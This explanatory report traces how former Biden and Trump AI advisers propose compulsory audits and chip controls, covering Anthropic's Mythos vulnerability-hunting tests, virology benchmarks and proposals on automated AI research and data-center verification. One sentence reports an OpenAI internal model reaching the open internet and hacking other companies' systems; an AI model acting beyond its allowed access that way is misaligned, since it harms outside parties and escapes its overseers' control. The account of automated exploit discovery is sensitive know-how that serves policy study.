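# How former Biden and Trump advisers propose to prepare the US government for advanced AI

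## The advisers and the policies they made

On May 4, 2026, Ben Buchanan and Dean Ball, who had made artificial intelligence (AI) policy for opposing presidents, published a joint program in The New York Times. Buchanan was President Joe Biden's special adviser on AI. Ball worked in President Donald Trump's White House for four months in 2025 and was the main drafter of the AI Action Plan, the administration's general statement of AI policy. In *This Is What Should Unite the Right and the Left on A.I.* (2026), which the Foundation for American Innovation also carries, Buchanan and Ball argue that AI already poses immediate risks to national security, that the United States lacks a strong plan against them, and that leaders of both parties could support the same remedies. The main remedies, according to the AI Law Wiki (2026), are tighter export controls on AI chips and compulsory safety audits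 of the most advanced models.

The program concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Frontier developers are the few companies that build these models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The program addresses catastrophic risks, which are risks of harm on a national scale, such as an attack on infrastructure, an engineered pandemic or the loss of control over an AI system. The policies of both the Biden and Trump administrations include export controls and pre-release testing to counter such risks. Export controls let the Commerce Department forbid or license the transfer of goods, software or technology to foreigners. Pre-release testing checks a model for dangerous abilities before the public can use it.

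The government has less control over AI than it had over several earlier technologies. The Defense Department funded the development of nuclear weapons, spy satellites, radar and the early internet, so officials understood the work and could steer it. Buchanan made this point in a December 2024 interview at CSIS, a Washington think tank (*International AI Policy*, 2024), and has repeated it since. He acknowledges that Washington funded much of the early research on AI, but private companies pay for today's large models and decide what to release.

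### What a White House adviser can do

Ball worked at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which controls only its own small budget and cannot order a department to do anything, as he explained in Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, an interview from a few weeks after he left. Advisers there draft, explain and persuade. In the interagency process, every department with a stake in a policy comments on the draft, and the comments often conflict. The person drafting the policy settles those conflicts, and Ball had that role for most of the time the Action Plan was being written.

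Buchanan had a similar kind of influence. In a late 2025 interview, ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, he said that someone from Anthropic could go much deeper than he could into how companies train their models. His own advantage, he said, was that he understood enough to explain it to the president, the national security adviser Jake Sullivan and the senior aide Bruce Reed, whose jobs covered far more than AI.

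A policy's force depends on its form. An executive order is a written command from the president to federal agencies, and its operative word, Ball noted, is "shall." A national security memorandum works in much the same way for national security matters. A plan or strategy only makes recommendations. None of these is an act of Congress, so a later president can undo any of them without Congress.

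Advisers also know less than outsiders might suppose. Ball said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean W. Ball on America's AI Action Plan* that under the Paperwork Reduction Act, a federal employee must go through a formal process before asking more than nine people or companies the same question. AI companies carefully script their briefings for officials, and Ball came away suspecting that he had known more about the labs before he joined the government. White House computers could not run the companies' products. Buchanan said he had no access to them at work for practically his whole time there, and Ball found the same ban in force, which he traced to a law on presidential records. Ball did use AI outside the drafting, mostly to research statutes and to rehearse objections a skeptical agency lawyer might raise. He says it wrote none of the plan.

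Each man served one president, as political advisers normally do. Ball says an adviser's job is to achieve the president's objectives, whatever the adviser might privately prefer. Career officials, at least in principle, keep their posts when the presidency changes hands. Vinh Nguyen, the chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, worked with Buchanan under Biden and stayed on into Trump's second term, but was then fired. Buchanan called him one of the best civil servants he had ever worked with and blamed the activist Laura Loomer for the firing.

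Ball complained that career staff gave him memos with two hours to approve them and without the extensive context he needed, and he concluded that the "deep state" is real. He and his co-author on the joint article each know only one administration from the inside, so their agreement, though unusual, combines two partial views.

### Buchanan and the Biden policies

Buchanan came to the White House in 2021 from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, where he directed a project on AI and cybersecurity. Jason Matheny, the center's founding director and by then a White House official, hired him on loan under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets agencies borrow specialists from universities and think tanks. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) draws on documents that record the arrangement.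 Buchanan replied that both Biden and Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts.

Before joining the administration, he had argued in a 2020 Foreign Affairs article that the contest with China over AI depended on computing power, and that Washington was wrong to focus on data. On the staff of the National Security Council, the president's forum for foreign and defense policy, he and a few like-minded colleagues spent 2021 and 2022 pushing for limits on the sale of advanced chips to China. The administration imposed them on October 7, 2022, weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

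Ben Buchanan became special adviser for AI in June 2023 and held the post until January 2025, according to Legal Tech News' *Former White House Special Adviser* (2025). A biography in the Berkman Klein Center's *A Conversation with Ben Buchanan on National Security and AI Policy* dates the title from 2021, apparently counting his earlier job as part of the later one. In The Ezra Klein Show's *The Government Knows AGI is Coming* (2025), Buchanan said the post existed because Biden had insisted that the government could not deal with AI at its usual pace. Part of the work was recruitment, and Buchanan estimated that the administration hired more than a thousand people across many agencies in 2023 and 2024 to build its capacity on AI.

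Biden signed his main order on October 30, 2023. *Executive Order 14110* (2023) fills 36 pages of the Federal Register and covers subjects from health care and hiring to housing and public safety. Most of it gave tasks to federal agencies, but one provision required the leading developers, which had already promised to test their models for safety, to give the government the results. The legal basis for this requirement was the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets a president direct private industry for national defense.

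Buchanan called this the closest that the administration came to regulation. It applied only to the top couple of labs. He said they had no warning of it and were not all thrilled. One chief executive estimated that compliance took about one employee-day a year. The rule required only reporting, so a developer could still release a model whose results looked alarming.

The order did not settle whether to restrict open-weight models. Weights are the numerical settings that training produces, and some developers publish them so that anyone can run and alter the model. This helps other researchers build on the work, but it also makes safeguards easy to remove. After taking public comment, the administration concluded in July 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions.

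Biden's officials also set up the AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. The institute had no power to compel developers, but they could sign agreements letting government experts examine their models before release, as OpenAI and Anthropic did. Buchanan thought the government's expertise attracted the companies. Their engineers told him they knew little about where AI meets biology, a subject on which the government had long employed specialists.

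The 2023 order also called for a national security memorandum, which the White House published on October 24, 2024. The memorandum dealt mainly with frontier models, which it defined by their closeness to the "cutting-edge of performance" on public benchmarks (quoted in ITPro's *Three things you need to know about the US National Security Memorandum*). It made the Commerce Department the developers' main contact in government. The AI Safety Institute had 180 days to pursue voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release (Center for Health Security, 2024). According to Lawfare, the tests were to cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical weapons, and a system's ability to act on its own.

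To counter espionage, the memorandum also made foreign operations against American AI companies a top-tier target for intelligence collection and required agencies to give the companies timely warnings, according to Mondaq's *The Biden Administration Issues National Security Memorandum on AI*. It called for defense and intelligence agencies to adopt frontier models faster and included a long passage on uses that the government ruled out.

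The 180 days ended in late April 2025, three months into the next presidency. But in December 2024, Buchanan reported that OpenAI had released a system a few days earlier, after letting the institute examine it.

Buchanan saw no conflict between such precautions and speed. His favorite comparison was with the American railroads, where accidents were common until companies and government agreed on safety standards. Block signaling and air brakes then allowed trains to go faster. Trump's supporters in the technology industry saw the administration's approach as far more threatening. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen said that senior Biden aides told him in May 2024 that the government would confine AI to two or three large companies, control them directly and leave no room for start-ups. When Klein played him the clip, Buchanan said that he had met Andreessen once, recalled a talk about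 start-ups and competitiveness, and pointed to the order's long section on competition. The administration's actions fit Buchanan's description better, but Andreessen was describing plans for a second Biden term, which nobody can now check.

### What Trump revoked and what replaced it

Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, the day he took office, as part of a long list of revocations (CounselStack). Another order, which the Federal Register (2025) printed on January 31, instructed the president's advisers on science, AI and national security to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to write an action plan.

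The developers' duty to hand over test results ended when the order was revoked. The memorandum's status is less clear. It was a separate document, but it carried out a section of the revoked order and so fell within the review. Buchanan told Klein in March 2025 that Trump had not repealed it, but by the end of that year he said he did not know its status. In his last days in office, Biden had signed another order to speed the building of data centers and their power supply. Trump replaced it in July 2025 with an order that relied less on federal land, issued alongside the AI Action Plan. Ball was among those who wanted the change. He did not think land was holding construction back.

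After about ten years at policy think tanks, Ball started a newsletter on AI in January 2024 and became known there for criticizing SB 1047, a California bill to regulate the largest models. Soon after the November 2024 election, he published a list of proposals for the next administration, whichever party had won. The list led to conversations with Michael Kratsios, Trump's choice to direct OSTP, who offered him a job. The paperwork then took months. Congress sets OSTP's small budget, so many of its staff formally belong to other bodies. The Foundation for American Innovation's biography, *Dean Ball*, lists a post at the National Science Foundation as well as the one at the White House.

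Ball started in April 2025, and within two or three weeks the plan was, by his estimate, two-thirds to three-quarters of the way to its final form. He drew on more than 10,000 public comments and on ideas he had mostly worked out before he arrived, because in his experience nobody at the White House has time to think. He spent the next two and a half months bargaining with agencies. He showed each agency only the passages that concerned it, so he was in effect running 20 to 40 small reviews at once, which gave him a great deal of control as the drafter. He feared that if every department could comment on everything, the text would leak and the bolder ideas would be cut.

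Ball also benefited when Marco Rubio, who was both Secretary of State and head of the National Security Council, reorganized the council's staff in late May. Any AI work that the council had been sharing passed to Ball by default. OSTP then had perhaps 25 or 30 people, and former employees had told Ball that it had about 150 under Biden.

The administration published the plan in July 2025. It contains more than 90 recommendations under three headings. Agencies could carry out each recommendation with their existing funding and legal powers. Many concern permits for data centers, electricity, and the use of AI in science and defense. Others are similar to what Buchanan's office might have proposed. These call for work on evaluating models, on biosecurity and on understanding how models function internally. They would also have the intelligence agencies track the abilities of China's frontier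 developers and share more information with the officials who enforce export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's former national security adviser, endorsed the plan.

Trump announced the plan alongside the vice president and five cabinet secretaries, but he did not sign it, and it binds no one. This is its largest formal difference from Biden's policy. Because the plan only makes recommendations, it could not restore developers' duty to report test results. It also depends on White House staff to keep asking whether agencies have acted. Ball, who said implementation was the hard part, left soon after the plan was published. He was expecting his first child and was convinced that he was better at writing policy than at supervising it.

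### What passed from one team to the other

The Trump administration kept the AI Safety Institute, which tests AI models, in the Commerce Department but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Fortune's *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* (2026) reported that in early May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI to examine models before release. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models the public has never seen. Under Biden, the institute's first partners were only OpenAI and Anthropic.

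The voluntary part of Biden's policy on frontier models lasted and grew, while Trump revoked the one compulsory part within hours of taking office. In December 2024, Buchanan had predicted "far more continuity than not" and said the parties did not really differ on testing, domestic infrastructure and competition with China. He expected disagreement over how domestic agencies should use AI, but did not single out the compulsory rule on test results, which he still defends, as being at risk.

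The two men have said little about the handover itself. Buchanan said in that December interview that his side had done everything it could to ensure an "orderly, professional transition," and that he would gladly meet Trump's team if they asked. His later interviews with Klein and ChinaTalk describe no such meeting. Ball sought out former OSTP staff from every administration since Bill Clinton's second term and asked them how to be effective there. That would include Biden's staff, but Ball arrived in April, well after the transition. Contact between individuals is therefore well documented, but it is unclear whether the outgoing and incoming teams ever went through the AI files together in the winter of 2024–25.

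The two administrations also differed in attitude, which a list of surviving programs can obscure. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that governments had been too self-conscious and too risk-averse about AI. Klein suggested to Buchanan that this was a real break, because the new officials would rather fix damage afterward than slow down to prevent it. Buchanan agreed that the culture was different but said the new team should be judged on what it did. Klein then asked what the parties were even arguing about, if Biden's officials had believed that such a powerful technology was a few years away and had made almost everything voluntary.

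Buchanan replied that officials should understand a technology before they act on it, and that his team had tried to leave working institutions to its successors. He said the new administration would have to decide whether to keep leaving open-weight models alone, whether to loosen the safeguards on military use, and whether to eventually make developers' voluntary tests mandatory. In March 2025 he would not say what it should decide, but fourteen months later he and Ball wrote that audits should be mandatory.

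## What a Biden adviser and a Trump adviser proposed together

Buchanan and Ball addressed the Times article to both Congress and the executive branch. "Congress should mandate audits of A.I. developers' safety claims and processes," they write, as quoted in *The Federal AI Moat*, a hostile essay in The Dossier. They want the audits carried out by independent expert bodies overseen by the government.

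An audit here means an outside check that uses nonpublic information, such as internal test results and security practices. Biden's 2023 order relied on developers' own tests, but under the new proposal an outsider would examine the company. Because a statute would require the audits, a new president could not cancel them on the first day in office. The phrase "claims and processes" suggests that an auditor would check whether a company does what it says it does. Unlike licensing, the proposal would not require developers to get permission before releasing a model, and it leaves open what happens to a developer that fails an audit.

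Buchanan and Ball's other main request, for tighter chip controls, rests on a view of the contest with China that many people in Washington share. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, argues that computing power will probably decide that contest, because developers with more of it can train larger models and run more experiments. China's best AI chips are much less capable than American ones, and Feith attributes a good part of the widening gap to export controls. Buchanan and Ball likewise describe a competition with "authoritarian powers" over who will control AI's future.

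### The argument

Laid out as premises, the case that Buchanan and Ball make runs roughly as follows:

1. AI is improving very quickly. At the start of Biden's presidency it could barely produce coherent paragraphs, and it now outscores human experts on many tests.
2. AI will speed up its own development, because researchers will use it to design still more powerful systems.
3. Some of the dangers, in cyberattack and in biology, are already here.
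4. The federal government, which they call "distracted and sclerotic," is too slow to manage the technology on its present course.
5. Leaders of both parties could accept the same security program.

The two advisers conclude that Washington should quickly adopt a "strategic blueprint" for AI. They slightly understate what AI systems could do in January 2021, when OpenAI's GPT-3 could already write passable paragraphs, but AI has clearly improved since then.

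The most important premise is that serious harm is already possible, because it makes waiting much harder to defend. Fast progress and automated AI research are reasons to expect trouble later, but a reader who accepts both could still prefer to learn more before legislating, as Ball had long been inclined to do. The prospect of automated research adds urgency because each improvement could shorten the time before the next one and leave officials less time to respond.

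The two men cite a cybersecurity announcement from Anthropic and a comparison between AI models and expert virologists to support their claim that the danger has arrived.

### What Anthropic found with Mythos

Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, about four weeks before the article, and declined to release it to the public. According to The Dossier, Buchanan and Ball wrote that Mythos had found "thousands of critical vulnerabilities" in foundational software, and that attackers could use the model against power grids, hospitals and banks. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker crash a program, steal its data or take control of it.

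*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tested the model. Researchers put a program and its source code in a container with no internet connection and told Mythos, in effect, to find a security hole. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, ran the program to check, and wrote a report with a demonstration if it succeeded. Many copies worked in parallel, each on a different file, starting with the files the model had ranked as most likely to contain flaws. Another copy then filtered out the trivial reports. The researchers concentrated on zero-days, which are flaws unknown to a program's developers, because the model could not have memorized them from its training data.

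One of the zero-days had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years. It let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. The thousand runs that found it cost under $20,000 in total and turned up several dozen other findings. Another flaw, 16 years old, was in FFmpeg, a library that nearly every major video service relies on. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching the problem, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Carlini and colleagues did not rate the FFmpeg flaw as critical and thought it would be hard to turn into a working attack. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, Mythos chained several flaws together to go from an ordinary user's access to complete control of the machine.

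Earlier models could find flaws too. Claude Opus 4.6, the last model Anthropic had released to the public, found about 500 zero-days in open-source software, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). But Mythos was much better at exploiting them. Carlini and colleagues gave both models a set of known flaws in the part of Firefox that runs code from web pages. Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos did so 181 times and gained partial control in 29 more cases. On a wider set of about a thousand open-source projects, Opus 4.6's worst result was a single crash of middling severity, while Mythos took full control of ten fully patched programs.

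Anthropic engineers with no formal security training also asked Mythos to look for a way to take over a machine remotely, went to bed, and had a complete exploit in the morning. This may matter more for national security than the number of flaws, because a lack of skill has been one of the main limits on attackers.

The total is less certain than the individual cases. Professional contractors checked 198 of the model's reports by hand and gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of them, and a rating within one level in 98%. Anthropic sends its reviewers the most severe findings, so the 198 are not a random sample of the model's reports. Carlini and colleagues estimated that, if the same rates held for the rest, Mythos had found over a thousand more critical vulnerabilities and thousands more of high severity. Buchanan and Ball's phrase "thousands of critical vulnerabilities" therefore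 goes somewhat beyond the company's estimate, unless they meant "critical" in its everyday sense.

There was little outside confirmation in April. The maintainers of OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux had patched the flaws described above, but maintainers overall had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities. For some of the others, Anthropic published cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints of documents it promised to reveal later. When it does, outsiders will be able to check that it already had the documents when it published the hashes.

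Gwern.net's *May 2026 News*, a newsletter, links to an account of the work to harden Firefox with Mythos and notes that more security bugs turned up in April than in the previous 15 months combined. The technology blog Yaabot reports that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, confirmed the model's abilities in its own evaluation. Yaabot also says that Mythos completed a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, which no earlier model had done.

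The Dossier dismisses the Mythos announcement as marketing and calls the threats to grids and hospitals "entirely hypothetical." Anthropic does have a commercial interest in the subject. The article discloses that Buchanan is an outside adviser to the company, and a Ben Buchanan, with no affiliation given, is listed as a contributor to the technical account. But the maintainers of OpenBSD and Linux patched the reported flaws, which they would have had no reason to do if the flaws weren't real.

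The complaint about hypothetical threats has more merit. Anthropic ran these tests on software in isolation, and an attacker would need several more steps to turn a flaw in one program into a blackout. Carlini and colleagues themselves expect such models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, but they worry that before then, attackers might move faster than the people who write and install patches.

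Much then depends on who has access. Anthropic at first shared Mythos with 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and with more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. It warned that similar abilities would soon spread, and Axios reported at the time that OpenAI was finishing a comparable model for a small set of companies. In October 2026 Anthropic began offering qualified security professionals three tiers of access to its most capable models.

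The Mythos episode is good evidence of present danger but much weaker evidence for compulsory audits. Anthropic discovered the model's abilities, published an account of them and held the model back, although no federal audit law required it to do so. The case for compulsory audits also depends on some developers being less forthcoming or overstating how well their safeguards work, and the Mythos episode does not help settle whether they will.

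### The comparison with virologists

Buchanan and Ball also point to language models that outperform virologists. They are almost certainly referring to the Virology Capabilities Test, whose first results were reported in 2025. It was created by researchers from the Center for AI Safety, MIT's Media Lab, the Brazilian university UFABC and SecureBio, a nonprofit that works to prevent pandemics. The researchers consulted virologists to write very hard practical questions about troubleshooting laboratory procedures. Time reported that virologists with doctorates averaged 22.1% in their own declared areas of expertise, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that the leading model beat 94% of the experts.

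The scores look low partly because of the marking. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a format in which each question offers four to ten statements, and a respondent gets credit only for selecting every correct statement and no incorrect ones. Random guessing would succeed about one time in 15 with four statements and about one time in a thousand with ten.

Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, tested 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025, running each one ten times on eight biology tests. The best score on the virology questions that need no images more than quadrupled over that period, and o3 did twice as well as the experts.

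o3 was a year old when the Times article appeared. In November 2026 Reflection AI, an American developer, published results for 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on the 107 text-only questions from a revised version of the test. Experts had scored 21.1% on those questions. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 led with 56.4%, and Reflection's own model, Beam, scored 52%. o3 had answered a different set of virology questions, so its 43.8% is not strictly comparable with these scores. On a companion test about pathogens that biosecurity specialists consider possible weapons, all 13 models scored between 48.3% and 61%, while the typical expert scored below 31% on questions matched to his or her own field.

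Congress has little power to make a company in China submit to an audit. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimates that the best open models lag the best closed ones by four to eight months. If that is right, audits of American frontier developers would cover a new ability mainly in the months before others can release open models that have it. Chip controls could affect Chinese developers, but only by slowing them down.

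A high score on a virology test is also far from proof of the ability to make a weapon. Test takers have to work out what went wrong in an experiment, but they don't have to perform one. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the research, reports that controlled studies found limited evidence that general-purpose models gave people much more threat-related ability than the internet did. It also cites a 2026 study in which novices using a language model were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet, but all the tasks were on a computer. The review concludes that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work, where hand skills and unwritten know-how still matter.

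The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds "substantial uncertainty" about the practical effect, because a weapon-maker still needs materials and equipment, and studies of how much AI actually helps are difficult to run. Seth Donoughe of SecureBio, who helped write the virology study, told *Time* that the results made him a "little nervous" because virtually anyone could now consult an expert that would walk them through complex laboratory work without judging them.

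The biological evidence for immediate risk is weaker than the cyber evidence. A working exploit against real software is a usable weapon, so a test that produces one measures the danger almost directly. Virology questions test knowledge, which is one part of what an attack requires, and researchers do not yet know how much difference that knowledge makes.

### How far each author had moved

Ball started further from the joint position than Buchanan did. In an interview after he left the White House, he described himself to 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, as "a regulation sceptic and techno-optimist." He worried about where AI might lead, but he was more afraid that the country would lock itself into a poor arrangement and so cause the outcome it was trying to avoid.

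Ball took a similar position in October 2025 on a bill from Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, calling it "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI," according to Reason (2025). The bill would have set up a federal evaluation program under the energy secretary and required developers of advanced AI to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Developers that deployed a system without first complying would have been fined $1 million a day. The program would also have had to recommend ways to manage or prevent artificial superintelligence, with nationalization among the possible options.

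In his own draft federal statute, Ball does favor transparency requirements for the largest developers only, which he says would not burden start-ups. He also criticizes a growing "patchwork" of state rules on how developers design, train, test and release models. The draft would leave states their authority over how people use AI, and over general matters such as consumer protection and crime.

Compulsory audits go further than disclosure, but not as much further as Ball's description of himself might suggest. A company that must publish its safety practices can still overstate them, and an auditor checks what it published. Hawley's bill would have made compliance with a federal program a condition of deployment, but the request in the Times would not. Ball could therefore endorse compulsory audits and still object to a veto.

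Ball's other statements that spring fit this reading. Four days after the article, Rozenshtein, Frazier and Ball (2026) discussed on the podcast *Scaling Laws, Rapid Response* why the executive branch lacks clear legal authority to require vetting before release. They also discussed a voluntary plan by Frazier and Ball for CAISI to "kick the tires" of new models. When the White House intervened informally over the deployment of Mythos, Ball called the result "highly improvised," according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*.

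Mythos alone probably does not explain the change in Ball's views. In February 2026, two months before Anthropic's announcement, Ball published two newsletter posts on recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI systems help build better AI systems. He subtitled the second "What is the policymaker to do?", so he was already treating automated AI research, later a premise of the joint article, as a problem for government. After Mythos, he could also point to a present danger.

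Ball's position on chips had hardly changed. The AI Action Plan already sought to deny adversaries advanced computing power. In testimony to a House committee in November 2025, Ball (2025) called American controls on chip-making equipment sound and said the main shortcoming was that allies had not matched them. His chief example was deep ultraviolet lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. The Dutch company ASML makes almost all of the advanced ones. These machines are a generation behind the best equipment, but factories can use them to make nearly cutting-edge chips as well as older designs.

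Buchanan had pushed for chip controls since 2021, so he too had changed his position mainly on how much the government should require of AI companies. The joint proposal goes further than the reporting duty he defended in office, and further than requiring developers to run their own tests, because independent experts would examine the companies' methods as well as their results.

### What the agreement leaves unsettled

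Buchanan and Ball say they "disagree on plenty" (quoted in the AI Law Wiki), but they ask both parties to keep catastrophic risk out of partisan fights. Their belief that the parties could agree looked more plausible in the weeks after publication. On May 15 the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, published Yusuf Mahmood's *America Needs a Comprehensive National Security Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in which he wrote that AI product releases "are now national security events." In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) describes a remarkable shift among Trump officials after Mythos, when for months they had dismissed such risks and concentrated on overriding state AI safety laws.

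Bullock and Ball agree that a danger exists but disagree about what to do, most clearly about pre-emption, the overriding of state laws by federal ones. Bullock thinks the Great American AI Act is the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but that the bill as written would do more harm than good because it would override too many state laws. Ball, in his own draft statute, objects to state rules on how developers build and release models. If Congress accepted both requests in the Times article, it would still have to decide whether federal audits should replace those rules or add to them.

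The NonZero Newsletter criticized Buchanan over a ChinaTalk episode about Mythos, saying he belonged to a generation of policy experts with little interest in even discussing cooperation with Beijing. It argued that some AI dangers, like a pandemic, threaten both countries, so each has a selfish reason to cooperate. The columnist Thomas Friedman and The Economist had also called for the two governments to work together. Chip controls, which treat China as a rival to hold back, don't rule out cooperation on particular dangers, but they may make Beijing less willing.

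The two advisers complain that the government is too slow to keep up with AI, but their own program would rely on it. Officials would have to approve the auditors, judge the quality of their work and decide how to respond to a bad report. The government would also have to track chips through foreign resellers. Having outside experts do the technical examination reduces how much officials need to know, but somebody in government must still know enough to oversee the experts.

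## The case for building government capacity first

Some former officials want the government to close that gap in its knowledge before it decides how strictly to regulate AI. They reason that the government will need staff, information, computing power and plans whatever it decides. Poorly informed officials may restrict the wrong things or fail to notice when restrictions have become necessary.

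Buchanan made a similar argument about six months before his joint article with Ball. In their Foreign Affairs essay *The AI Grand Bargain*, Buchanan and Collins (2025) proposed an exchange between Washington and the frontier developers. Tantum Collins worked on technology on the National Security Council staff from 2023 to 2025.

### What each side would give

Developers have funded their own work so far, but Buchanan and Collins think money alone will not get them the electricity, foreign researchers and protection from spies they now need.

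Anthropic, which Buchanan advises, estimated that AI would need 50 gigawatts of new power in the United States by 2028, about as much as Argentina uses. Companies can pay for power plants but cannot approve transmission lines or shorten environmental reviews. If they built data centers in the Gulf instead, a host government could shut one down during a dispute with Washington.

Buchanan and Collins cite a Georgetown study of work from 2010 to 2021, which found that 70% of the top AI researchers in the United States came from abroad. They want Washington to welcome foreign researchers, and they criticize the Trump administration's $100,000 fee on applications for H-1B visas, the usual route for skilled workers. A thief who copied a model's weights would avoid the cost of training it. To guard against spying, Buchanan and Collins want the government to share intelligence about hacking attempts,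 help companies vet foreign recruits and advise them on security.

In return, developers would help the military and intelligence agencies buy frontier models and learn to use them. Buchanan and Collins point out that Britain and France invented the tank in the First World War but suffered in the Second because Germany mastered its use first. Developers would also explain their work to officials, and companies with national security contracts would have to meet strict security standards, as other defense contractors do.

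The former advisers concede that executives may hesitate to work with a slow and technically ignorant government. They respond that past partnerships made money for companies, as when Ford earned revenue by building B-24 bombers. They also want to keep the limits on domestic surveillance and human rights abuses in Biden's 2024 memorandum, partly because developers and the public would not otherwise trust the arrangement.

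An unresolved weakness of the exchange is that developers could stop cooperating after receiving government help, much of which, like a new power line, is hard to take back. Buchanan and Collins propose no penalty for doing so. They admit that grand bargains "often work better as tag lines than as policy," and they expect constant renegotiation.

The essay also leaves safety testing voluntary. It acknowledges, however, that if a single user could cause a catastrophe with AI, officials would have to consider sweeping rules, even if those rules hindered innovation somewhat. Closer contact with developers would help officials recognize that situation. By May 2026, Buchanan wanted compulsory audits as well.

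### The 23 recommendations

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to "deliberately pace" the development of automated AI. They were worried about automated AI research, the use of AI systems to design and improve AI systems. The letter did not define pacing and gave little evidence. That August, Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, examined the letter's claims in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (2026) and made 23 recommendations.

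Saif Khan was director for technology and national security at the National Security Council and the Commerce Secretary's principal adviser on AI policy, according to a biography, Institute for Progress' *Saif Khan*. He held the council post under Biden, since a profile from ARLIS, a University of Maryland research laboratory, was online by April 2024 and described him as then serving there. The biography does not date the Commerce post. Khan also helped organize or draft *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), which presents the findings of a workshop on automated AI research at the Georgetown center where he and Buchanan had both worked.

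The Institute for Progress team found reasonable support for the letter's claim that developers are moving toward fully automating their research. The length of the software tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people, was doubling about every seven months. It found less evidence about the consequences. As of August, the research group Epoch AI saw no recent acceleration in general AI abilities, and the arguments about danger were mostly qualitative.

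Because of that uncertainty, Fist and his co-authors looked for measures that would meet five conditions. Each should:

- target only activities that could cause serious and irreversible harm
- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible
- cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the feared risks never appear
- not put cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage
- not create a regulatory body that someone is likely to misuse.

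The resulting recommendations serve seven purposes:

1. To make automated research visible, developers would voluntarily publish more about it. Congress would require them to disclose how they manage its risks, report incidents and publish the principles they train their models to follow. It would also protect whistleblowers (recommendations 1 and 2).
2. To give officials expertise, Congress would provide CAISI with at least $84 million a year. The White House would make the Commerce Department the lead agency on frontier AI, and intelligence agencies would study Chinese developers more closely and help protect American ones (3 to 5).
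3. To prepare for sudden progress, CAISI would write guidelines that include thresholds for unacceptable risk (6).
4. To make agreements checkable, CAISI and industry would form a consortium to develop ways of verifying what AI data centers are doing. It would supply test hardware, run prize competitions and coordinate a pilot data center. Federal science agencies would fund research, and intelligence agencies would track foreign computing power (7 to 12).
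5. To limit damage, the government would help find and patch flaws in critical software, require screening of orders for synthetic DNA and spend $80 million a year on early warning of new pathogens (13 and 14).
6. To gain time, the United States would extend its lead over China with tighter chip controls, better protection of model weights, action against the copying of American models, and more electricity and data centers (15 to 21).
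7. To keep cooperation possible, Washington would discuss guidelines and verification with Beijing and work with other countries' AI institutes (22 and 23).

The case for better information rests partly on a recent incident in which one of OpenAI's internal models reached the open internet and hacked into other companies' systems. According to the Institute for Progress, neither California's law on frontier AI nor New York's would have required OpenAI to disclose the incident. The institute also wants CAISI to place staff inside AI developers, where they could follow major projects and models that the public never sees.

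The verification proposals are the most experimental. One method is to meter a data center's electricity, because training a model tends to produce large, coordinated peaks in power use, while running a finished model for customers tends to use less power, more evenly. An operator might disguise one as the other, so inspectors could also rerun a small sample of the center's computations to see whether the results match the operator's account. Even by some optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world work on such techniques. Fist and colleagues think Washington may already be able to enforce limits on American companies by threatening legal action. A reliable international agreement is harder, and they argue that without better verification, governments would probably have to rely on intrusive measures, such as large-scale inspections or shutting data centers down.

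### How a threshold for automated research would work

The sixth recommendation comes closest to a plan for slowing AI. CAISI would set thresholds after taking public comments from developers, chip companies and outside evaluators. The institute mentions several possible thresholds without endorsing any: a rate of improvement across successive models, the discovery of an efficient attack on a widely used encryption system, or an AI accident that causes more than a set amount of harm.

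Anthropic already has a threshold of the first kind in its safety policy. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the threshold is met when Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The increase must also plausibly come from AI doing the research, not from more computing power or other inputs.

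If CAISI adopted this rule and a developer's models had been gaining 10 points a year on a broad index of abilities, the threshold would be 20 points a year. To apply the rule, CAISI would need the developer's scores for its internal models, because the public versions may be months behind. It would also need to know how the developer divides its computing power, how much research its AI systems do and how often people check that work. Staff inside the company could collect some of this information, and outside evaluators could test it. Intelligence agencies would have to watch Chinese developers, with much less access.

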